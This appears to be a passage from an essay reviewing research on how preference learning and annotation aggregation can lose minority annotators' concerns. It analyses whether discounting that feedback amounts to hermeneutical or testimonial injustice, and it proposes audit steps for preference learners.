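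Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling a model several times. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that a set of four such answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, and one with survival values 30% of the time. If every answer were equally likely to be traditional, the 15% figure would mean that about 4% of answers were traditional and about 8% of pairs included one.

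A further experiment tested whether this prevents models from learning. The researchers took prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge choose the answer closest to a particular value, such as traditional values. The judge stood in for an annotator who cared only about that value. They trained Llama models on its choices and measured how often the trained model's answers were closer to the target value than the original model's. With ordinary candidate answers, the trained models did little better than chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the rate rose to between 70% and 90%.

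The judge made some mistakes, agreeing with human labels on 86% of comparisons for one contrast and 78% for the other. But the researchers used the same judge throughout, so its mistakes can't easily explain the improvement. The failed runs went wrong because the candidate answers were too alike for a preference to show, not because anyone had discounted the judge's choices.

This remedy works only if the model can write the missing answer. It works for religious consolation, because so much has been written on the subject. If neither the model nor the researchers can think of the answer somebody wants, asking for diverse values won't produce it.

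### Lists of qualities to rate

Developers can also ask about particular qualities of an answer. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) models the reward as a weighted sum of ten qualities: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The weights depend on the prompt, but the same ten qualities are used every time. GPT-4o, rather than a person, judged which of two answers did better on each quality.

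Laguna and colleagues use such a list because it makes a reward model much easier to inspect. But the list has the same problem as the robot with three features. Someone may prefer an answer because it doesn't talk down to them. The list has no entry for that, so the model has to attribute the choice to helpfulness or readability, or treat it as noise.

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) goes further in fitting people's reasons to a list. It has a language model infer why an annotator preferred an answer, using five domains: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. The language model must pick exactly one of five features in each domain. That allows 3,125 explanations of a choice, but there is no option for "some other reason".

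The number of points on a rating scale can also matter. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. They then used the toxicity ratings to fine-tune seven models. Fine-tuning on five-point ratings reduced the models' toxicity score by 0.242. When they collapsed the same ratings to "agree" or "disagree" and dropped the neutral ones, the reduction was 0.198. Some of that gap may come from the smaller number of ratings, but a two-point scale also removes the difference between mild unease and outrage.

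### What a majority vote removes

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) made an early measurement of what majority votes leave out. They worked out the majority label for each item in three datasets, on hate speech, sentiment and emotion, and used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each annotator agreed with those labels.

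For some tasks, such as spotting joy, the majority label represented most annotators about equally well. But for disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. In the sentiment data, more than 450 of 1,481 annotators had very low agreement with the majority. These figures probably understate the disagreement a little, because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority label.

Low agreement can come from carelessness, so Prabhakaran and colleagues also compared groups. They could do this only for the sentiment data:

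| Annotators | Average agreement with the majority label (kappa) | Difference within the category |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.42 | Significantly higher than Black annotators (p = 0.03) |
| Black | 0.37 | |
| Moderate | 0.42 | Not significant |
| Conservative | 0.40 | Not significant |
| Liberal | 0.38 | Not significant |

Men and women didn't differ significantly either. The racial gap of 0.05 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.26 within each group, so many Black annotators agreed with the majority more than many white annotators did. The statistical test is also slightly puzzling because its printed degrees of freedom imply more annotators than the dataset contains.

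Later papers sometimes overstate this result. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues cite it for the general statement that aggregated judgments agree disproportionately with white annotators, but it supports that statement only for one sentiment dataset. It also doesn't cover the smallest groups, because Prabhakaran and colleagues left out every group with fewer than 50 members. The dataset had four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander annotators, two Middle Eastern annotators and one non-binary annotator.

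### Subtle sexism

In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) studied what annotators lose when they are outvoted, but made no claim about who those annotators were. In EDOS, one of their two datasets, three annotators labelled each sexist post as one of 11 types. The researchers compared the majority label with the "minority" label, the one that the fewest annotators chose.

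Five types that are harder to recognise, including backhanded compliments and condescending advice, made up 26% of the minority labels but 11% of the majority labels. One post said that a woman who had driven into a garage door was good at stunt work, and that women weren't good at much else. The majority labelled it a descriptive attack, and the minority labelled it a backhanded compliment.

Part of this increase is automatic, because a rule that always picks the least popular label will favour rare types even if people click at random. So Pandya and colleagues had an expert examine 100 disputed posts from each dataset. The expert judged that someone could explain and justify the minority label in 76% of the EDOS posts and 69% of the posts from the other dataset. One expert's opinion isn't strong evidence, but it suggests that carelessness wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

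Most of the valid disagreements in EDOS arose because several labels fit but annotators could choose only one. For the stunt-driving post, the majority still recorded that the post was sexist and lost only a finer point about how it was sexist, which is a milder loss than failing to see any sexism.

In the other dataset, annotators chose categories for each post's content and phrasing, and those choices determined whether their label counted as "sexist" or "not sexist". Using minority labels instead of majority labels raised the share of posts labeled sexist from 31.5% to 34.3%, which Pandya and colleagues take as a sign that majority votes overlook some sexism. But annotators disagreed about roughly a third of the posts, so these figures imply that the minority label was "sexist" only slightly more often than "not sexist" (about 18% of all posts versus 16%).

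Training on majority labels can make the loss worse. Condescending advice made up 3.3% of the majority labels in the EDOS test data, but a BERT language model trained on majority labels applied that label to only 0.15% of posts. The models were poor at telling the 11 types apart whichever labels they learned from, so much of the gap is probably due to a shortage of examples, which a majority vote makes worse for subtle types.

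### Keeping the disagreement

Ali and colleagues tested what happens to a trained model when researchers don't take a vote. On average, three people had rated each answer, and they disagreed at least slightly about 85% of the time. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and fine-tuned models on each version:

| How they combined the ratings | Change in the models' toxicity score |
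|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Took the average | −0.229 |
| Took the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Used only the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

The majority vote did barely better than asking one person. Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many labels as averaging did but hardly improved the result, so the amount of data can't be the whole reason majority voting did worse than averaging. One person's strong objection shifts an average but not a majority vote. Requiring unanimity did worst, perhaps because so few answers qualified.

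Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, which seems right for this task. But they measured success with a toxicity score from GPT-4o-mini, and a model can get a lower score without reflecting the particular concerns of the people who were outvoted.

### A review of 346 papers

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) screened 30,897 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 346 in which labelling was a substantial part of the work. Their most solid finding is that most of these papers focused on the Global North. It was the focus of 252 papers (72.8%), while 35 (10.1%) focused on the Global South and 33 covered both. Only 29 papers were mainly about AI alignment or RLHF, compared with 99 about subjective judgments such as toxicity and sentiment. Most of what we know about outvoted annotators therefore comes from labelling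 text rather than training chatbots.

The review also gathers results from individual studies:

- Changing the demographic make-up of a simulated jury altered 14% of verdicts on whether comments were toxic.
- In one body of research, 42% of experiments excluded minorities before the analysis by dropping categories with few members.
- Annotators who feared losing their pay gave the answer they thought the client wanted.
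- People who checked a machine's suggested labels tended to confirm any that looked plausible.

The last two are troubling because they leave no record of disagreement. If a worker suppresses an opinion before clicking, even a dataset that keeps every label won't contain that opinion.

Munir and colleagues also call the majority vote "a site of discrimination", say that it typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective, and argue that community experts should have a veto over automated labels. They read the 346 papers in their review for recurring themes, which can't establish how often majority votes have this effect. Their search also made it easy to include critical papers, since terms such as "epistemic justice" and "positionality" were enough to get a paper past the first filter. The evidence on gender is mixed. Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant difference, and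 Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues list several studies in which gender didn't predict disagreement. The case for a community veto rests more on a view about who should decide than on evidence from the reviewed papers.

### One score for everyone

Suppose a developer avoids all these problems, offers good answers and keeps every label. A standard reward model still has to give each answer one score. Say that 80% of annotators choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time, while the other 20% choose B 95% of the time. Overall, A wins this share of comparisons:

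0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.57

When β is 1, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.57/0.43), or 0.28 points in favour of A. The minority's strong preference has narrowed A's lead but not reversed it.

The next stage of training widens A's lead again. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal trained model gives each answer with probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. If A and B start out equally likely and τ is 0.1, the odds become e^2.8 to 1, or about 17 to 1. The chatbot then gives A 94% of the time, although A won only 57% of the comparisons. The minority, which almost always prefers B, gets it in 6% of conversations.

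A shared reward model can still adapt to some differences between users, because it scores an answer together with the prompt. It can learn to score a religious reply higher when the user has mentioned their church, but not when the user writes only "I'm struggling with a loss".

Training a separate model for each group reduces the averaging but doesn't end it. Ali and colleagues trained such models on equal amounts of feedback from each group. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic, on a 100-point scale, than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored almost 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', as did models trained on white people's ratings compared with Black people's. But people within each group also disagreed a lot, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The effect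 of gender was smaller than the 8-point gap between majority voting and keeping every rating.

The emotional awareness scores need careful interpretation because GPT-4o-mini judged every group's model by one standard. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but Black participants had rated the same answers as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. A lower score for the model trained on Black participants' feedback might only mean that their idea of emotional awareness differs from GPT-4o-mini's.

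### Whose opinions reward models reward

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on existing opinion data. The main source, OpinionQA, has 493 questions from Pew surveys with answers from 60 American demographic groups. The method works like this:

1. Give the reward model a survey question with each possible answer in turn, and record the scores.
2. Turn the scores into shares that add up to one, with higher-scoring answers getting larger shares.
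3. Measure the distance between these shares and the shares of a group's members who gave each answer.
4. Convert the distance to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, and average over the questions.

How closely a model matched people overall depended mostly on which model it was, with scores on PRISM ranging from 0.732 to 0.930 for all respondents together. But the models tended to rank the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. Agreement was strongest for income (0.91) and party (0.83), and almost absent for citizenship (0.05).

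People from the American South, people with less formal education and people earning under $30,000 a year were among the best matched, which one might not expect if reward models simply favoured the privileged. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were the worst matched.

One possible explanation is that some groups are more evenly divided than others. Suppose a reward model scores two answers equally, giving each a share of 50%. A group that splits 55 to 45 gets a match of 0.95, and a group that splits 90 to 10 gets 0.60. The model favours neither group's opinion, but the divided group looks much better represented. People with strong political views are likely to answer more uniformly, which would lower their rank for every model whose scores are nearly level. Elle doesn't report a test that would rule this out. So the study shows that the models match groups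 unequally, but not that they push chatbots towards the opinions of poorer Southerners.

Elle also tried telling the reward models whose preferences to apply, for instance by adding a short description of the person to the prompt. This had very small effects, and most models matched a group better without the description.

### Have large models already read about everyone?

One could object that none of this involves missing concepts. A robot may have only three features, but a large language model has been trained on memoirs, forums and scholarship by people from a vast range of groups. On this view, the model may give their concerns too little weight, but it is very unlikely to lack a concept of them.

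To assess this, we need to separate three conditions. The model may lack a concept entirely, so it can't distinguish the cases that concept covers. It may represent the concept but produce a score that barely depends on it. Or it may represent only a distorted version, as when it associates disability mainly with incapacity.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) shows how a reward model could represent a concept without rewarding it. The method breaks the model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features and gives each one a weight in the final score. Feature 36785, for example, responds to text that offers guidance and support, and has a small positive weight. If that weight were zero, the network would still detect supportive language, but the feature would not affect the score.

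The Community Alignment experiments give the best evidence for this condition. When researchers asked a model for diverse values without naming any, the share of answer sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* concludes that the models have learned about these values but don't express them by default. So the objection is largely right for large, well-documented groups, whose main problem is that they are given too little weight.

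However, an AI judge determined which answers counted as traditional. The experiment didn't test whether religious people found the model's version of their outlook accurate. Munir and colleagues cite work in which models that simulated diverse perspectives produced caricatures, and the judge might count a caricature as traditional.

Elle found more direct evidence of distortion by giving the reward models a question in which a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing. In one version, the Christian man confesses, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. Across a large set of such questions, two of the seven models tended to prefer the stereotyped answer, and all seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups. One model that did well on this test still preferred stereotyped sentences about every group in a different test.

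These results resemble, at least in their effect, what Falbo calls positive hermeneutical injustice, where bad concepts crowd out accurate ones. But the models date from 2023, and Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may well do better. A preference for a stereotyped sentence could also reflect a bad weight rather than a bad concept, because the test records only which sentence scored higher.

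None of these studies shows that a large model lacks a concept. That would be hard to show, because researchers need the concept themselves before they can write a test for it. The World Values Survey, the Pew questions and the lists of stereotypes all cover subjects that people have discussed for decades. The closest case may be the failure of AI systems to understand the slang of today's children, which Munir and colleagues mention. More recent training data would probably fix that, but children's slang will have changed again by then.

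Carmita Wood's case suggests what an absent concept might look like. If a large language model were trained only on text published before 1975, its training data would include accounts of bosses who touched their secretaries and women who left jobs for "personal" reasons, but not the term "sexual harassment". With enough of these accounts, the model might detect the pattern, as the women in Farley's group did when they compared experiences. But its reward model would be trained on the judgments of annotators who mostly lacked the concept too and had little reason to prefer an answer that treated these experiences as a single kind of wrong.

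## Whether discounting unexplained feedback is a hermeneutical injustice

According to *Equity Bias* (2026), AI systems commit hermeneutical injustice when they lack the concepts to interpret marginalised people's experiences. Fricker's account has stricter conditions. Hermeneutical marginalisation must cause a gap in the concepts a society shares, the gap must prevent someone from making a significant experience intelligible, and this must put them at an unfair disadvantage. Whether discounting unexplained feedback meets these conditions depends largely on the case.

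### The robot that discards a push

Someone keeps pushing a robot's arm towards the table, and the robot, which has no feature for the table, keeps returning to its old path. Taking the conditions in order:

1. Society has no gap here. Anyone in the room can see that the person wants the cup lower, and only the software can't represent it.
2. The person fails to get this across to the robot, but the height of a cup is hardly a significant experience.
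3. Marginalisation doesn't explain the failure, since in the experiments the researchers themselves chose which feature to leave out.
4. The disadvantage is a cup that stays too high.

The robot is just badly designed for this person. This isn't testimonial injustice either, because nobody doubts the person out of prejudice. It also isn't contributory injustice, because nobody has refused to use a concept that a marginalised group had developed.

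The verdict could change with a different user, such as a woman who has little strength in her arms and uses a robot to eat. She keeps nudging the spoon aside because turning her head to the left hurts, but the software has features only for speed and spilling, so it treats the nudges as noise. Eating matters a great deal, and she relies on the robot for it. If the designers never consulted disabled people, that probably explains the missing feature. The only element of hermeneutical injustice still absent is a gap in society's shared concepts, since a human carer would understand her as soon as she explained. In that respect she resembles Fricker's Joe, who could make himself understood to almost anyone except the police. But she belongs to a marginalised group and Joe didn't, so she has a stronger claim than he does to have suffered an injustice, whether or not it is called hermeneutical.

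The robot could also discard her pushes because a tremor affects how she makes them, even if it has a feature for the concern behind them. Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, take from Medina the idea of a "performatively produced" hermeneutical injustice, in which listeners find people unintelligible because of how they express themselves. Her case would fit if the designers had calibrated the software only on people with steady hands and this was part of a wider habit of leaving disabled people out.

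### The down-weighted minority annotator

In the example with ten annotators, Dawid–Skene scored the three minority annotators at 68% and the others at 95%, though all ten were equally careful. The label "harmful" conveys what the three think, and the pipeline records it correctly before giving it less weight, so there needn't be any conceptual gap. The three annotators are in a similar position to Marge, whom Greenleaf understood but didn't believe, so testimonial injustice is the natural candidate.

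*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) measures testimonial injustice as a shortfall, which is a speaker's reliability minus the credibility they receive. Calculating it requires first deciding what the annotators should be reliable about. If being reliable means expressing one's own group's view, the shortfall is 0.95 − 0.68 = 0.27 for each minority annotator and zero for each majority annotator. If it means giving the one correct label, and the majority's view is correct, 0.68 is a fair score and nobody has a shortfall. The paper also counts a shortfall as an injustice only when it is systematic and reflects prejudice about people's identity, and Dawid–Skene receives no information about anyone's identity.

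Now suppose the three recognise a coded insult that the other seven have never come across. This time there is a gap, and the "true" label rests on the majority's ignorance. If nobody has explained the insult to the developers, and marginalisation has kept the group's knowledge from spreading, this looks like the hermeneutical injustice that Goetze calls ghettoization. If the three have explained it and the developers still score people by agreement, contributory injustice fits better. All these cases can produce the same score of 68%, so we can't tell from the score which wrong has occurred, or whether any has.

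### The concern that no question offered

Carmita Wood could at least say that her reasons were "personal", which might have led an attentive official to ask more. A religious annotator who has to choose between two secular replies has no way to give even a vague reason like this.

Even so, religious consolation is a poor example of hermeneutical injustice. Designers have the concept, and models write religious replies when somebody asks for variety. Leaving these replies out is closer to the omission of Black soldiers from British war films, where no concept was missing. It's also unclear whether religious people are marginalised in the relevant sense. They outnumber the non-religious in many countries, though they may have little say in how AI companies write annotation tasks.

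The case is much closer to hermeneutical injustice when the people who write the questions also lack the concept. Imagine that a company in 1974 had asked annotators to compare two replies to a woman whose professor kept touching her. One reply recommended patience and the other a new job. An annotator with Wood's experience might have felt that both replies missed something she couldn't name, and chosen one anyway. This meets all four conditions. Society lacked the concept of sexual harassment, the experience was serious, men had dominated the making of concepts, and women who asked for help would have kept getting bad advice.

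Once the women's group had coined its term, a company that heard the term and still left it out would have committed a contributory injustice instead. Testimonial injustice doesn't fit, because the annotator never gets to say anything that somebody could disbelieve. A company that never recruited women at all would fit another category in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025), participatory injustice, which is Christopher Hookway's term for shutting someone out of a shared practice such as scientific inquiry.

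### A learner's concepts and a society's

Writers on AI use "hermeneutical injustice" both when a machine lacks a concept and when a machine causes people to lose a concept or never acquire it. Discounting unexplained feedback mainly involves the machine's concepts, so only part of this literature bears on it directly.

Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, come closest with "generative hermeneutical ignorance", a generative model's lack of the interpretive frameworks to understand human experiences. Their example is a 2023 slideshow made with the image generator Midjourney, in which a time traveller takes selfies with people from the past. Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors beam at the camera like modern Americans, and Spanish conquistadors smile beside Aztecs. Kay and colleagues add that the raters whose preferences guide fine-tuning don't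 catch such mistakes. That's plausible, because a rater who doesn't know the smile is out of place has no reason to mark the picture down.

*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) cites a similar argument by Helm and colleagues that language technology is precise in the languages of dominant groups but much less able to represent concepts specific to marginalised communities.

Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, traces such gaps to "epistemic conformism", a tendency to treat information as relevant only if, and only because, it is statistically dominant. This seems too strong for today's large language models, which can discuss many rare subjects, but it describes scoring annotators by agreement almost exactly. Miragoli also considers how these gaps limit what people can learn about themselves. In one example, a girl called Irina searches Google to understand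 her feelings for other girls and mostly finds sexualised material written from a heterosexual point of view.

Milano and Prunkl are mainly concerned with society's concepts. Personalised services show each user something different, so users can't easily compare what happens to them. Milano and Prunkl call this "epistemic fragmentation". A woman who sees only adverts for badly paid jobs doesn't know what men are seeing. When an American health-care algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients, researchers discovered the problem, not patients. Crowdworkers who label items alone are in a similar position, although Milano and Prunkl don't discuss them. Someone who loses work for disagreeing with the majority may never learn that others disagreed for the same reason. Discounting could therefore make it harder for people to form a new concept by comparing experiences,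 as the women in Farley's group did.

Mollema's "generative hermeneutical erasure" also concerns people's concepts. The Akan people of West Africa use the word *okra* for what gives life to the body. When Mollema asked ChatGPT in July 2025 what gives life to the body, along with similar questions, none of the answers used Akan concepts. Mollema accepts that a language model can define the word, but worries that communities will gradually stop using such concepts if the systems they rely on never use them. This is a prediction, and Mollema calls the example hypothetical.

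*Beyond Distributive Justice* (Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument that advertising can keep a useful concept from a group or flood the group with a distorted version of it. For instance, Alzheimer's campaigns often target older people, so a younger person may not recognise their own early symptoms.

### Opioid risk scores

*Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi 2023) applies Fricker's account condition by condition to NarxCare, software that American doctors were using to score patients for their risk of misusing opioids. NarxCare predicts behaviour instead of learning what people want, so it isn't a value learner, but patients face a similar problem because nothing they say can change the score.

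Kathryn, a young woman with endometriosis, needed opioids for severe pain. A hospital sent her home without an explanation, and her gynaecologist stopped treating her because her score was very high. She later understood that strong medicines for her sick pets had raised the score, but she couldn't find a way to clear her record.

Pozzi argues that the case meets three conditions:

1. The software has an unwarranted privilege, because it fixes what counts as a risk of addiction and neither patients nor doctors can amend the result.
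2. This gets in the way of understanding and communication between them.
3. Marginalised patients suffer most. The score rises with long journeys to a doctor and a history of sexual abuse, for example, which counts against rural patients and women.

Pozzi calls this "automated hermeneutical appropriation". It also weakens Fricker's remedy of better listening, because doctors can risk their licences by prescribing to patients with high scores.

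Kathryn clearly suffered a serious wrong, but it's less clear that it was a hermeneutical one. Pozzi agrees that society has an adequate concept of addiction and says the problem is that the software's meaning has drifted from it. Anyone could follow Kathryn's explanation about the pets, but no one would act on it. Pozzi also says that Kathryn became hermeneutically marginalised when the hospital sent her home, but marginalisation is supposed to explain that outcome. Clanchy made the same objection about the officer who dismissed Joe. Lost credibility seems to be the more basic problem. Pozzi thinks testimonial injustice occurs here too, and quotes a doctor who would confront patients with the report and tell them they hadn't been honest.

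### Objections and replies

A learner's features aren't a society's shared concepts. The charge of hermeneutical injustice fails in the cup case because of this difference, which *Equity Bias* overlooks. But if designers and annotators all lack a concept, the learner will probably lack it too, as in the 1974 example. An institution can also make the learner's interpretation the only one that affects a decision. Wood's friends understood her, but she still didn't get benefits. If a benefits office let a value learner decide claims, a missing feature could do as much damage as the gap in the official's vocabulary did. Whether that damage was a hermeneutical injustice would still depend on why the feature was missing.

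Designers often leave concepts out innocently, because they can't include everything. Miragoli notes that Google gives better results for the meaning of "Hey Jude" than for a song by Paolo Conte, and Conte's fans have no grievance about that. Miragoli uses "minoritarian" in a purely statistical sense and connects rare content with minority groups through a separate argument about who writes most of what is online. Milano and Prunkl make the connection more directly, saying that groups underrepresented in training data can't contribute equally and that this can be regarded as unjust hermeneutical marginalisation. But a group may be underrepresented only because it is small, so to show injustice, one has to show that people kept the group from taking part.

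An accidental gap can also become culpable. Kay and colleagues warn that developers' position makes them less likely to notice such gaps, and that they may not fix them even when they see evidence. If a group has already explained what is missing, the complaint becomes one of contributory injustice.

On Fricker's account, hermeneutical injustice doesn't require a prejudiced listener, so the defence that a machine has no prejudices doesn't answer that charge. That defence matters for testimonial injustice, though. Miragoli treats prejudice more as a structural flaw in people's surroundings than as an attitude. Mollema says that AI systems can downplay what people contribute "in a mechanically automated way". Kay and colleagues warn that any algorithm that assigns credibility automatically risks testimonial injustice.

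Stretching "prejudice" this far erases Fricker's distinction between prejudice and honest error, such as Solomon's low opinion of women before he went to university. It seems better to look for the prejudice in people. Developers who score annotators by agreement may not realise what this does to a careful minority. If they find out and keep excluding the same people, they start to resemble Solomon when he still holds his opinion after studying beside able women. A system that predicts β from demographic background comes even closer to ordinary prejudice.

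A method can also be unfair without prejudice. Munir and colleagues distinguish *niti*, justice as consistent rules, from *nyaya*, justice as the removal of manifest wrongs. Scoring everyone with the same formula is consistent but may leave a manifest wrong in place.

Ignoring people may harm them less than misreading them. Kathryn would have been better off if NarxCare had ignored her pets' prescriptions instead of counting them against her. But ignoring people can still be unjust, because users whose concerns the learner does represent get what they ask for. Ignoring is also harder to notice. A robot that misreads someone's pushes may start steering around laptops, but if it ignores the pushes, the person eventually stops pushing. Dotson calls a more serious version of this "testimonial smothering", in which speakers hold back what they know because they expect their audience not to take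 it in.

Some preferences shouldn't influence a system at all. As Miragoli points out, conformism screens out unpopular views whatever their quality, so the people it excludes could be climate scientists or neo-Nazis. A learner that acted on everything it had previously ignored would serve both. But a learner can understand a preference without adopting it, by giving the relevant feature a zero or negative weight. It may need the feature to reject the preference, since a chatbot can't reliably avoid a coded racist insult that it can't recognise. Including the feature also lets people ask developers to justify its weight, which they can't do if the developers never thought of the feature.

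Some unexplained feedback reflects no preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' responses on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", which people produce without holding any opinion, to genuine preferences. They argue that developers should find out which kind of response they have collected before deciding how to combine the responses. Discarding a random click wrongs nobody, so the charge of injustice requires evidence that people have a real concern.

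### How the wrong depends on the annotators' role

Coyne distinguishes three models of annotation, and whether 68% is a fair score for the minority annotators depends on which model is used. The model in which annotators provide evidence has two versions.

| What annotators do | What discounting the three does |
|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Corrects people who got the designers' view wrong |
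| Provide evidence about facts | May discard knowledge that only they have |
| Provide evidence about a community's preferences | Misreports the community, so that a 30% minority looks like 10% |
| Exercise authority as representatives of the public | Takes away most of their votes |

OpenAI used the extension model for InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and when choosing annotators they applied a soft cutoff to candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne thinks worries about diversity are misplaced on this model. That seems right about the annotators. But if the designers lack a concept, choosing annotators who agree with them makes it less likely that anyone will supply it. The users then have a complaint, even if the annotators do not, because they have to live with the result.

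The charge of epistemic injustice fits best when annotators provide evidence about facts, such as whether an answer would harm someone. Standpoint epistemology holds that social position affects what people can know. Coyne uses it to argue that outsiders often can't anticipate how a decision will harm a group, and that developers therefore need a wide range of annotators. Yet Coyne also says that checking annotators by how well they agree with each other suits factual questions. These two pieces of advice conflict when only three annotators in ten can see the harm, because those three will get low agreement scores.

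A pollster who gave people less weight for disagreeing with the majority would misreport what a community finds offensive. Coyne calls pipelines whose methods conflict with their purpose in this way self-defeating. Coyne also thinks an unrepresentative pool of annotators does minorities a representational harm, as their absence from politics or art does.

On the authority model, annotators form a "mini-legislature", and their answers count because they are a random or representative sample of the public, not because they know more. Discounting their answers is then mainly a political wrong. A minority can lose a fair vote without suffering an injustice, but Dawid–Skene cuts the three annotators' share of the vote by two thirds. Coyne adds that majority rule is easier to defend when those who lose one vote have a chance to win others. In the example, the three lose nearly every time the groups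 disagree.

Coyne recommends choosing a model of annotation for each task. Designers can decide on a chatbot's tone, annotators can supply evidence about medication doses or community standards of offensiveness, and a representative group should decide how the chatbot handles political controversies. But instructions are often too vague for annotators to know which role they have. OpenAI told annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they couldn't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgment, so a dissenting label may only mean that someone understood the job differently.

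Some companies may also describe annotators as independent experts or representatives but remove those who disagree with the designers. Coyne compares this to laundering, because responsibility for the system seems to pass to the annotators while the designers keep control.

### What would have to be true

The charge of hermeneutical injustice holds only if five things are true of a particular system and a particular group. Evidence could count against each of them, and if one is false, a different complaint may remain.

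| What would have to be true | What would count against it | What complaint might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the group share a significant concern that affects their feedback | Their answers vary at random and their explanations have nothing in common | None, if the feedback is noise |
| The learner can't register the concern, because changing only that aspect of an outcome doesn't change its score, or because no question or answer lets people express it | The score changes, or the labels record the concern and a later step gives them less weight | Testimonial injustice, if prejudice explains the low weight, or an unfair method of combining votes |
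| The people who build the system or act on its results lack the concept too | They can already pick out examples of the concern | A design fault, or contributory injustice if they know the group's concept and refuse to use it |
| The gap exists because people kept the group from an equal part in forming the relevant concepts, including those in the system's features and questions | Groups of similar size that did take part have similar gaps | Bad luck |
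| The group gets worse results than people whose concerns the learner represents, and has no other effective way to be heard | Results are equally good, or a quick appeal to a person corrects them | Marginalisation that hasn't yet led to an injustice |

The requirement that designers or decision-makers lack the concept follows Fricker. Someone who accepts Pozzi's broader reading could drop it, and would then count many more systems as unjust. The other requirement is a shared concern, but people in Wood's position may answer inconsistently until they have compared experiences, so inconsistent answers alone don't refute the charge of injustice.

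The cause of the gap is probably the hardest thing to establish. Finding that one group's feedback gets less weight wouldn't be enough, and Quaresmini and colleagues acknowledge that the shortfalls they measure don't settle what makes the treatment wrongful. *From Efficiency to Equity* (2024) calls for more public datasets that identify which annotator gave each label, so that researchers can check how well preference models represent different people. To explain a gap, researchers would also need records of who chose the features, who wrote the questions and what the group had already told the developers.

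## How to audit a preference learner for silenced groups

Whether a group's feedback disappears, and whether it meant anything, are questions that an auditor can test. Any charge of hermeneutical injustice depends partly on the answers. The audit would go in this order:

1. Keep the raw feedback, with every weight and exclusion.
2. Compare how often the system discounts feedback from different groups.
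3. Test whether the discounted feedback is stable on repeated items and shared within the group.
4. Look for a concept that would explain it.
5. Check how the trained model treats the people whose feedback it lost.

### Which records to keep

For each piece of feedback, the log should record the item, the options offered, the answer, any comment, a code for the annotator, the date, the weight the system gave the answer, and any rule that removed the answer. For a robot, the log should record the push instead of the answer and the estimate of β instead of the weight.

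Exclusions can begin before anyone gives feedback. In *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), one dataset curator describes quality filters that removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it wasn't "perfect English". Munir and colleagues cite similar findings that an automated image filter excluded LGBTQ+ people and older women at higher rates. Annotators can't comment on items they never see, so the log should cover filtered items as well as filtered answers.

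The audit should also cover annotators' working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long periods of distressing work could change which answers annotators prefer. People on the same team might then agree for reasons unrelated to their values. This hypothesis has no results yet, and testing it would require records of what annotators had been working on and for how long, which researchers can rarely get.

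In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) offer dataset developers a questionnaire that covers much of the rest. They ask which perspectives the developers favoured or screened out, whether the annotators include the communities the finished system will affect, what patterns of disagreement the developers found, and how individual answers relate to the final labels. They don't ask for discount rates by group. In their hypothetical example, the developers of a toxicity dataset assume that careless answers are randomly distributed and leave any further checking to the dataset's users, whereas an audit would test that assumption.

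The survey of annotation reporting by Kunilovskaya and colleagues gives an idea of which records outsiders can expect to find. The table shows the share of annotation tasks for which papers on language technology reported each detail:

| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Annotation guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Any filtering or quality control after collection | 28.1% | 23.9% |
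| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

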